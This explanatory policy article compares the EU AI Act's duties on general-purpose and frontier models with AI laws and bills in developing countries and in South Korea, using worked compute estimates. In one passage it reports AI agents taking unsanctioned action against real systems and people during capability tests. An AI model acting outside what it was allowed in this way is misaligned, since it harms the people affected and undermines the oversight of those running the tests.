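# Why AI laws in developing countries rarely cover general-purpose and frontier models, and whether it matters

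## How do rules for AI models differ from rules for AI uses?

A law on artificial intelligence can regulate uses of AI, the models themselves, or both. Under rules for uses, a hospital that diagnoses patients with an AI system must meet requirements that a firm sorting holiday photographs need not. Rules for models apply to whoever builds a general-purpose model, normally the developer that trains it, regardless of what anyone later uses it for. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and software companies build the same model into very different products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

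Many developing countries are adopting or drafting AI laws, most of which regulate uses of AI. ("Developing" follows UN Trade and Development's grouping but excludes China, which has its own frontier developers.) Few of these laws place duties on developers of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, while their risks are global. Many of the new laws resemble the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which illustrates the difference because it has rules for both models and uses.

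### Sorting AI systems by use

Most of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use. How it treats a system depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online text of the Act's definitions, defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses a system for work.

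Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

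High-risk systems form the tier below prohibited uses, and a system can qualify in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and handling asylum claims. Annex I lists existing product laws, so an AI safety component in a lift or a medical device can also qualify. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on data of adequate quality, document it, design it for human oversight and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the system. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the tier by documenting why it poses no significant risk.

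A lighter tier requires only transparency. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), chatbots have had to disclose to users that they are AI systems since 2 August 2026, and deepfakes have had to carry labels. Other uses, such as spam filters and video games, face almost no requirements under the Act. The Commission must review the Annex III list every year, so the high-risk tier can grow one use at a time.

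### Duties on the model itself

Chapter V of the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which Article 3(63) defines by their "significant generality" rather than by intended purpose. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

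Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rough numerical test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative. A model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it lacks generality, and one below it may still qualify.

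The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classed as having "systemic risk".

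The Act comes closest to regulating frontier models as such in its rules for that class. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the EU market through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard moves as the frontier moves. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.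 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Providers of these models take on four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
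- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Training compute is a crude measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, yet the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. It can also miss a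 model that reaches the same capability with less compute, which is presumably why the Commission can also designate models.

### How the model rules arrived

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, sorted systems by use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The closest it came was a recital encouraging suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate with the companies that built regulated systems on them. Rules for general-purpose models emerged during negotiations. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a position with provisions on general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on providers of what it called foundation models, and negotiators for the two institutions settled on the present scheme that December. A government that used the 2021 text as its template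 would have found a full set of use-based risk tiers but no duties for models.

| Date | Rules for uses | Rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the tiers | None proposed |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | – |
| 2 August 2025 | – | Duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply | Commission can enforce the duties |
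| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions apply | – |
| 2 August 2027 | – | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to Annex III uses | – |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in Annex I products | – |

The model duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines began on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's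 first requests for information* (Mätzler).

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, widened the gap between the start dates of the two parts of the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In Chapter V, it changed only Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission approves codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance. So in December 2026 a frontier developer selling in the EU already faces enforceable duties, while a company selling software that ranks job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

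### Two models in numbers

A common approximation puts the compute for training a language model at

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

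Take two imaginary models, each of which its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens. One has 8 billion parameters and the other 400 billion.

- Smaller model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.
- Larger model: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Both models exceed the 10^23 mark, so they would normally count as general-purpose models, and their providers must meet the Article 53 duties. The smaller model used about a fourteenth of the compute above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The larger one used 3.6 times that threshold, so its provider must notify the Commission and, unless it rebuts the presumption, meet the Article 55 duties.

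BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* says the Commission's guidelines accept estimates based on a model's architecture, as here, or on hardware use. The hardware method is a useful check on the first. If the developer runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that in practice, the chips together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations in about 65 days. Neither method is exact. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula should include only that fraction. The threshold also applies to cumulative compute, so training after the main run counts too.

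Suppose a software company licenses the larger model, trains it further on a billion tokens of job applications, and sells the result to a supermarket chain as a tool that ranks candidates. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The extra training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which is 1/5,000 of that threshold. The software company therefore has no model duties, but it is the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it must manage the tool's risks, check its data, document it and assess its conformity. The supermarket chain, as deployer, must assign someone to oversee the tool and tell applicants about its use.

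The model's developer keeps all its Chapter V duties whatever the model is used for. The hiring tool adds a duty under Article 25(4), which requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help it will give. This duty arises only because somebody put the model to a listed use. Under a law with only duties of this kind, a developer would have none until its customer entered a regulated field.

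If the software company had chosen the smaller model, its duties and the supermarket's would be the same, because the high-risk tier doesn't depend on how capable the underlying model is. Only the model developer would have fewer duties: those in Article 53 or, for a qualifying open-source release, just the copyright policy and the training summary.

The larger model's developer might also offer it to the public as a general chatbot. The developer would then be the provider of a system as well as a model, and would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and add machine-readable marks to the chatbot's output. The prohibitions would also apply to the chatbot, but the high-risk duties would apply only if the developer intended it for a listed use. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises both the model and the chatbot if the same company or group provides them.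 If an unrelated company ran the chatbot, that company would have the transparency duties, and a national authority would normally supervise it. People who use the chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act, because the definition of a deployer excludes such use.

Without Chapter V, the product that gives the public the widest access to the model's abilities would be subject to some of the law's lightest requirements.

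### What an assessment of uses can miss

Suppose the larger model learned enough biology in training to give competent help with making a virus more dangerous. The maker of the hiring tool will test whether it invents credentials or marks down women with the same qualifications as men. The maker has no reason to test the tool's knowledge of virology, and a tool that returns only a ranked list of candidates might never reveal it. The makers of a tutoring program or a medical scribe could also assess their products honestly and pass without finding the capability. The chatbot does expose it, but the chatbot's tier requires only disclosure and labelling, so nobody has to test for it there either.

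Schwab and colleagues write in general terms that training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, but no single application reveals them. Requiring a model's provider to evaluate it means looking for these capabilities in the model itself, before hundreds of products have inherited them, though the evaluation may not find them.

Some harm occurs before a model is put to use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A test has no customer and no intended purpose in the sense of Annex III of the EU AI Act, so the Act's use-based tiers hardly apply. Chapter V, which governs general-purpose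 models, also covers such tests only imperfectly, because Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development but the definition in Article 3 excludes models still in research and prototyping.

Use-based rules can address dangerous capabilities. Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Omnibus's new prohibitions go further and can apply to a system that nobody designed for intimate or abusive images, if its training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators can write a capability into a use-based law, but they first have to know which capability to name. In this case they acted after "nudification" apps had spread, and acting after misuse has begun is much harder to accept where the first serious misuse could kill thousands of people.

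Model duties cannot replace the tiers either. The developer of the larger model cannot know who applies for jobs at the supermarket, how its managers read the rankings or what local employment law requires. Discrimination there may become apparent only when somebody examines the tool in use.

### Catastrophic risk and the harms on high-risk lists

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as major cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, or AI help with mass-casualty weapons. By contrast, the high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, according to the Omnibus's recitals. These are mostly ways a system can do its assigned job badly or unfairly.

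The number of victims only partly separates catastrophic scenarios from the harms listed in Annex III. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, and a faulty controller on an electricity grid could hurt a great many people. Most catastrophic scenarios differ more in how the harm comes about. A model that helps someone build a weapon may not be malfunctioning at all. The person responsible may be a private user, outside the chain of providers and deployers, and the victims may live in a country where nobody sold the model. A regulator can also learn from the first hundred complaints about a hiring tool and order changes, but may have no comparable second chance after the release of an engineered pathogen.

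The EU's "systemic risk" only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. Recital 110 of the Act mentions lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. But the legal definition also covers wide effects on fundamental rights and society that fall short of catastrophe, and it concerns effects on the EU market. The reporting duty is broader still, since a single death can make an event a "serious incident". California's frontier-model statute, SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk", which Schwab and colleagues note has no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

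## How many developing-country AI laws place duties on model developers?

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru had general AI laws in force by March 2026, but none of these laws defines a general-purpose model or gives such models their own risk class. The three laws do leave out the EU's duties on model developers, as is commonly said, but the common claim that they copy the EU's use-based risk tiers is less accurate. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would place binding duties on AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Many developing countries have no binding AI law.

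### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The most detailed evidence on duties on model developers comes from Schwab and colleagues, who examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. UN Trade and Development classes ten of the twenty as developing economies: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa, along with the much richer Singapore, Taiwan and United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers read statutes, decrees, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and did not accept summaries or news reports as sources.

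They looked for rules in four areas:

- systemic risk assessment, meaning duties to assess harm to a whole sector or society (they set a lower bar for "systemic" than the EU Act does);
- evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it;
- prohibitions, with any monitoring for breaches;
- reporting of serious incidents.

They counted provisions, each usually one section of a law or document, and found 382 in 101 documents. For each provision, they recorded who owes the duty, how firmly it is worded and whether the document has legal force.

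The absence of a rule is harder to record than a rule, so the study has a procedure for it. A researcher ran the same search terms for every jurisdiction across official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the responsible ministries and regulators. The search was complete only when the researcher had checked all these sources and an outside expert had reviewed the results and named no other instrument. If the search found nothing in an area, the team recorded a confirmed absence, or recorded the coverage as uncertain if they doubted the search. The dataset has 205 confirmed absences. Schwab and colleagues accept that a better-resourced search could overturn some of them. The team also relied on AI-assisted translation for texts in Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German.

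Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, which leaves 41 for the other eighteen jurisdictions. Half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Twenty of the 101 documents are binding, and fifteen of those impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI or a related term such as generative AI.

The study found 136 government provisions on evaluation, of which only six are binding. Four of the six require someone to carry out an evaluation, and only two apply to the company that built the model.

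None of the ten developing economies has a binding evaluation duty on model developers in force. Only the EU and South Korea impose one, through Article 55 of the EU Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, and UN Trade and Development groups both with the developed economies. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, but their own section on evaluation includes the South Korean provision.

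The 22% figure comes from a dataset limited to documents that define general-purpose AI, or a subclass of it, or have rules that respond to risks specific to it. An AI statute with only use-based tiers could be excluded. This seems to have happened to Peru's AI regulation, since the only binding Peruvian instrument that Schwab and colleagues describe is a criminal statute. Their figures therefore cannot show how many countries have adopted use-based tiers.

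The sample also leaves out all of North Africa and Central Asia, and every Southeast Asian country except Singapore, so Kazakhstan and Vietnam are both missing. Only three of the jurisdictions are in sub-Saharan Africa. The team chose jurisdictions partly by region and partly by which languages the researchers could read, and they warn against generalising from the results.

### The developing countries in the sample

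Brazil has more binding law on general-purpose AI than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, yet none of it imposes a safety duty on a model developer. Its 18 provisions are in criminal, judicial and electoral instruments. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice requires courts to assess the AI they adopt and to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. A 2026 electoral resolution applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material and places no duty on the company whose model produced it.

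India's rules are mostly voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found twenty provisions in nine Indian documents. Only one of the documents is binding, a 2026 amendment to the rules for online intermediaries such as social networks. An intermediary that fails to act on certain unlawful material can lose its legal protection for what users post. The national AI guidelines of November 2025 are a non-binding strategy document that proposes a database of AI incidents and human approval for critical autonomous actions. None of India's incident-reporting provisions, binding or not, applies to model providers.

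The researchers found nothing in South Africa that met their scope test. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the country withdrew in April 2026.

Chile has only a government bill from May 2024. The bill defines general-purpose AI as a system that can perform a variety of tasks. It has four mandatory evaluation provisions for providers and deployers, as well as risk-assessment duties and bans, but no duty to report serious incidents. The researchers consulted two Chilean experts. One described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU Act, and said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. Both said the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill, and they expected it to go no further in its present form.

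Bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria would also put mandatory duties on providers. Schwab and colleagues describe these three bills and Chile's as the only instruments outside the EU that would combine binding evaluation, risk-assessment and incident-reporting duties on providers. They overstate what the Chilean and Nigerian bills would require, because their own dataset records no reporting duty in either.

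Whether a duty on a "provider" also applies to the developer of the underlying model depends on each bill's wording. According to the study, legislators outside South Korea have adopted the EU's high-risk category but not its category for general-purpose models. Evaluation duties therefore tend to depend on the context in which a system is used.

The three rich members of the developing group look much like the rest. Singapore's framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of safety tests but does not require them. Taiwan's economy-wide framework for classifying AI risks is guidance. The Emirates have 32 provisions, more than India, but the only binding ones come from the data protection regulations of a financial free zone in Dubai.

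### Peru's regulation

Peru passed a short law to promote the use of AI, Law 31814, in 2023. Most of the rules are in the *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025), a regulation from the prime minister's office (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros). It took effect on 22 January 2026, and its requirements phase in over one to four years, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

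The clearest case of use-based tiers in an enacted law is in Peru. According to PRCP's *Reglamento Uso de la IA en las relaciones laborales* (2025), Peru's regulation prohibits any use of AI that has an irreversible, significant and negative effect on people's fundamental rights or well-being. It classes a use as high-risk if it endangers human life, dignity, freedom or security, among other things. CELE's *Informe legislativo 18*, a review of Peruvian legislation, finds that the scheme broadly follows the EU's.

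According to DLA Piper's *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*, developers of high-risk AI must keep records, ensure human oversight and have policies on security, privacy and transparency. These duties depend on what the AI is used for. The company behind a tool that ranks job applicants has them because recruitment is on the high-risk list. The company that trained the general-purpose model inside the tool would have them only if it also counted as the developer of the high-risk system. Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI in Peru, and they recorded confirmed absences for risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting.

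### Kazakhstan's law

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and EY's *Law on Artificial Intelligence Kazakhstan* (2025) gives 18 January 2026 as the date it came into force. The law, which the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in an unofficial English translation, has three risk levels that at first look like the EU's. Article 17, however, sorts systems by what would happen if they broke down or stopped:

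- minimal risk, if a breakdown would barely affect users;
- medium risk, if it could make users' work less efficient or cause them moral harm or material damage;
- high risk, if it could cause a social or man-made emergency or do serious damage to defence, the economy, infrastructure or people's lives.

The owner of the system decides which level applies. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU and in Peru. In Kazakhstan it would probably be medium-risk, since a breakdown would slow a personnel department and some applicants might miss out on a job. A test based on breakdowns also works badly for misuse, because a model that gives someone competent help with a pathogen has not broken down, so its risk level would not reflect that ability.

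The law's risk-management rules partly make up for this, since they apply at every level and do not depend on a list of sensitive uses. Under Article 18, the owner or holder of an AI system must identify its risks, assess them "under conditions of foreseeable misuse", act on them and update the assessment at least once a year. A frontier developer that runs its own chatbot for people in Kazakhstan could have these duties as the system's owner, although the law has no article on when it applies to companies abroad.

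The law is less clear about a developer that only supplies the model. It defines an AI model as a software product developed to perform "specialized tasks", which is nearly the opposite of a general-purpose model. It treats a system as something that runs on one or more models, and it gives the main duties to the system's owners and holders. Khamidullina points out in a guide on the legal publisher Chambers' website that the law does not define the developer, distributor or integrator of an AI system. It also does not distinguish between transnational suppliers such as OpenAI, local companies that build on their products and the Kazakh owners of the resulting systems. If such a system causes damage, it may be hard to establish who is liable.

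Article 23 does regulate training itself, allowing developers to train models on copyrighted works only if the rights holder has not prohibited it in machine-readable form. The rule applies whatever the model is for, and is similar to the copyright policy that the EU requires of general-purpose model providers. It protects authors but does not address a model's capabilities. The law has no compute threshold and no requirement to test a model before release.

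### Vietnam's law

Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026. In the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law sets three risk levels based on a system's impact, the sector that uses it and the number of people it reaches. The law does not define general-purpose AI, but its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds, trains or fine-tunes a model, and developers must notify the authorities of serious incidents.

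Since March, Vietnam has legally required providers to report serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no provider outside the EU has such a duty in force. That may be true of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which did not include Vietnam.

### The count

The table covers the seven countries with a general AI law in force or a bill that would bind providers. Its entries for the four bills mainly follow Schwab and colleagues' coding.

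| Country | Status and date | Use-based tiers | Definition of general-purpose AI | Model duties | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Laws in force* | | | | | |
| Vietnam | In force 1 March 2026 | Three levels, by impact, sector and scale | None among its defined terms | None specific; a general incident duty reaches model builders | None in its risk levels |
| Kazakhstan | In force 18 January 2026 | Three levels, but by effect of a breakdown | None; a "model" performs specialised tasks | None specific; training must respect copyright opt-outs | None |
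| Peru | Law of 2023; regulation in force 22 January 2026 | Prohibited and high-risk uses | None | None | None |
| *Bills not passed by 30 July 2026* | | | | | |
| Brazil | Introduced 2023; Senate approved it in 2024 | Excessive, high and lower risk | Yes, as a type of system | Proposed duties on providers | None |
| Chile | Introduced May 2024 | Modelled on the EU's | Yes, as a type of system | Proposed duties on providers | None |
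| Kenya | Introduced February 2026 | Duties depend on a system's context | In the national AI strategy | Proposed duties on providers | None |
| Nigeria | Dated November 2025 | Duties depend on a system's context | Generative AI only | Proposed duties on providers | None |

None of the three laws in force defines general-purpose AI or has duties written specifically for developers of such models. Vietnam's incident rule is a general duty that also applies to these developers, so the count is one in three if general duties are included. Kazakhstan's copyright rule would make it two, but that rule has little to do with safety. All four bills would bind providers, and at least two define general-purpose AI. No law or bill in the table uses training compute to decide which models need stricter rules.

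The count includes only three enacted laws, so one more could change the share substantially. If Brazil's bill passed with its provider duties intact, the share of enacted laws with such duties could rise from zero to a quarter.

The twenty-jurisdiction sample leaves out El Salvador, Thailand, Malaysia, Egypt and Turkey, which a fuller count would include. El Salvador passed a law to promote AI in 2025, and governments or legislators in the other four have worked on AI bills. Smaller proposals are also common. CNTI, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, lists a general AI bill in Bolivia and at least six Argentine AI bills from 2025, on subjects from election disinformation to a national AI institute. One of these texts could contain a duty on model developers that is missing from the table.

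### How much have these countries copied?

Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that the EU AI Act has inspired few other countries. Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, both stuck in the legislature, and that Peru stood out for having AI laws that echo the EU's. Analysts quoted in the article doubted that Peru had the oversight capacity to enforce its rules. Most of the other governments Bologa looked at, including those of the UK, Japan and Singapore, preferred lighter or voluntary approaches.

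Lawyers who have read the Vietnamese law see more EU influence in it. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says many of its concepts are lifted from the EU Act. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026) agrees that many terms resemble the EU's but notes many discrepancies, as well as vague points that the government still has to clarify.

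Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of countries. Bologa's article doesn't mention Vietnam or Kazakhstan, which passed their laws in late 2025, and its evidence comes largely from rich countries. The rest depends on what counts as a copy. Kazakhstan's list of forbidden functions is very close to the EU's list of prohibited practices. It covers manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, discriminatory sorting by biometric data and some emotion recognition. Its risk levels share little with the EU's except their names. Vietnam borrowed the EU's provider and deployer roles, along with a lighter tier for systems that might mislead people about whether they are dealing with AI, and added its own developer role.

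So the borrowing is selective, and it is strongest in prohibitions, vocabulary and the idea of a high-risk tier. The definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, including those from the EU and other rich jurisdictions, show a similar selectivity. Of 52 definitions, 27 use the term "generative AI" and only eight use "general-purpose AI". More than two-thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many describe the kind of content a model produces, which can cover a small image generator as well as a frontier model.

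### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea has combined a risk-based law with duties for the most capable models. It does not belong in the count because UN Trade and Development has grouped it with the developed economies since 2021. It is still a useful comparison because Schwab and colleagues class both South Korea and the developing countries in their sample as jurisdictions without a frontier developer.

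Part of the AI Basic Act covers "high-impact" systems, which roughly correspond to the EU's high-risk tier but face a much lighter procedure. According to CEPA, the developer of such a system files a risk review with the Ministry of Science and ICT and can choose to seek outside certification. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU can fine a model provider €15 million, around 700 times as much.

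The act also has rules for models above a compute threshold, which an Enforcement Decree of 22 January 2026 sets at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Unlike in the EU, exceeding the threshold creates no presumption. The rules apply only if the model is also state of the art and meets a test for the severity of its risks.

At 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the imaginary model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens exceeds the EU's threshold but would fall outside South Korea's class, whatever it could do. The amount of training text that would bring the same model up to the Korean threshold is

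10^26 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 42 trillion, nearly three times as much. Even then the model would still have to meet the other two conditions.

The duties are to assess and manage risks, and they apply to "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and deployers. Schwab and colleagues found no mention in the act of any of the catastrophic risks they looked for, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. It does refer to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. The act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although in mid-2026 the authorities were consulting on a draft notice for operators above the threshold.

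On paper, South Korea places duties on model developers, which the three enacted laws do not. These duties cover a narrower class of models than the EU's, and the penalties would be minor for a frontier developer.

### Countries with no binding AI law

Most of the developing world is outside all these comparisons. The widest survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It checked whether each government had an active framework in a range of policy areas, and whether that framework was binding. In the Global South, 22% of the cases in which a framework existed had binding instruments, while the other 78% had only non-binding ones, such as strategies and guidelines. In the Global North, 58% of cases were binding.

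These are percentages of cases, not countries. The index counts each policy area separately, so one broad statute can produce several binding cases, and a country can have binding rules in one area and only guidance in another. The 22% matches the figure from Schwab and colleagues only by coincidence. They measured the share of provisions on general-purpose AI that are in binding law, across a sample in which half the members are rich countries by any standard.

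Binding rules are spreading mostly through the EU Act, which accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. Existing frameworks may also have little effect. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. Their evidence ends before Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their laws and Peru's regulation took effect, so the binding share in the Global South may have risen a little since.

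If a country has only an AI strategy, its lack of duties on model developers is very weak evidence of how its government regards frontier models, because a hospital there that diagnoses patients with AI has no binding AI-specific requirements either. Listing such a country with those that adopted the EU AI Act's risk tiers but left out Chapter V, on general-purpose models, would be misleading.

Countries without an AI law can still regulate AI through other laws. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) compared South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt and found that all four already regulate parts of AI through laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and finance. It describes the main problem as fragmentation more often than a complete absence of rules. A bank in Cairo or Nairobi that scores borrowers with a foreign model has to comply with such rules. Most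 of them apply to the bank, which usually cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model.

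## What does Vietnam's AI law require of a frontier model's developer?

A foreign company that offers a frontier chatbot in Vietnam has to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system, notify a ministry of the chatbot's risk level and act on serious incidents. It does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities before release. Vietnam came close to requiring such tests. Drafts of its AI law from October 2025 included duties for general-purpose models much like the EU's, but the final law has none of them.

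The National Assembly passed the law, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted in favour. The Government issued an implementing decree, Decree 142, in April 2026, and the Prime Minister issued a list of high-risk systems in June.

A company in California might train a frontier model, build a general chatbot on it and offer the chatbot to people in Vietnam under its own brand.

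### Developer and provider

The company has two roles under Article 3, developer and provider. LuatVietnam's English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), defines a developer as anyone who creates, trains or tests all or part of an AI model or system and directly controls the methods, data or parameters involved. A provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. If the company only sold access to its model, and Vietnamese firms built their own branded products on it, the company would still be a developer but probably not a provider. It would then have far fewer duties, because the law places most of them on providers and deployers.

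Under Article 2, the law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. Offering a chatbot there presumably counts, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reads the implementing decree as covering foreign entities. Training a model in California probably does not count. It is less clear whether the law covers the developer of an open-weight model, since a Vietnamese firm can download and run the model even if the developer has never done anything in Vietnam.

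### Classifying the chatbot

Article 9 sorts systems into three risk levels by their impact, sector and reach. A system is high-risk if it can cause significant harm to life, health, legitimate rights, public interests or national security. It is medium-risk if it can confuse, influence or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low-risk.

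Under that wording, a ministry could argue that a frontier chatbot is high-risk. A chatbot that can help someone attack a power grid could cause significant harm to national security, and it may have millions of users.

Decree 142 rules this reading out. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a newspaper legal advice column by Nam Dương, reproduces Article 6 of the decree, under which a system is high-risk only if it is on the Prime Minister's list. Article 6 also exempts AI models from classification unless they are components of a specific system. The company's chatbot therefore has a risk level, but the model behind it does not.

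The list, Vietnam's Prime Minister's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), has 46 entries in six sectors:

| Sector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Transport | 31 (25 of them on aviation) |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 |
| Education | 3 |
| Healthcare | 2 |
| Banking | 2 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 |

Many entries cover a system only if it acts without a person's approval, for example by closing a runway or granting a loan. The list omits recruitment, which is high-risk in the EU and Peru, and both healthcare entries concern surgery or treatment by robots. No entry covers general-purpose models or general chatbots.

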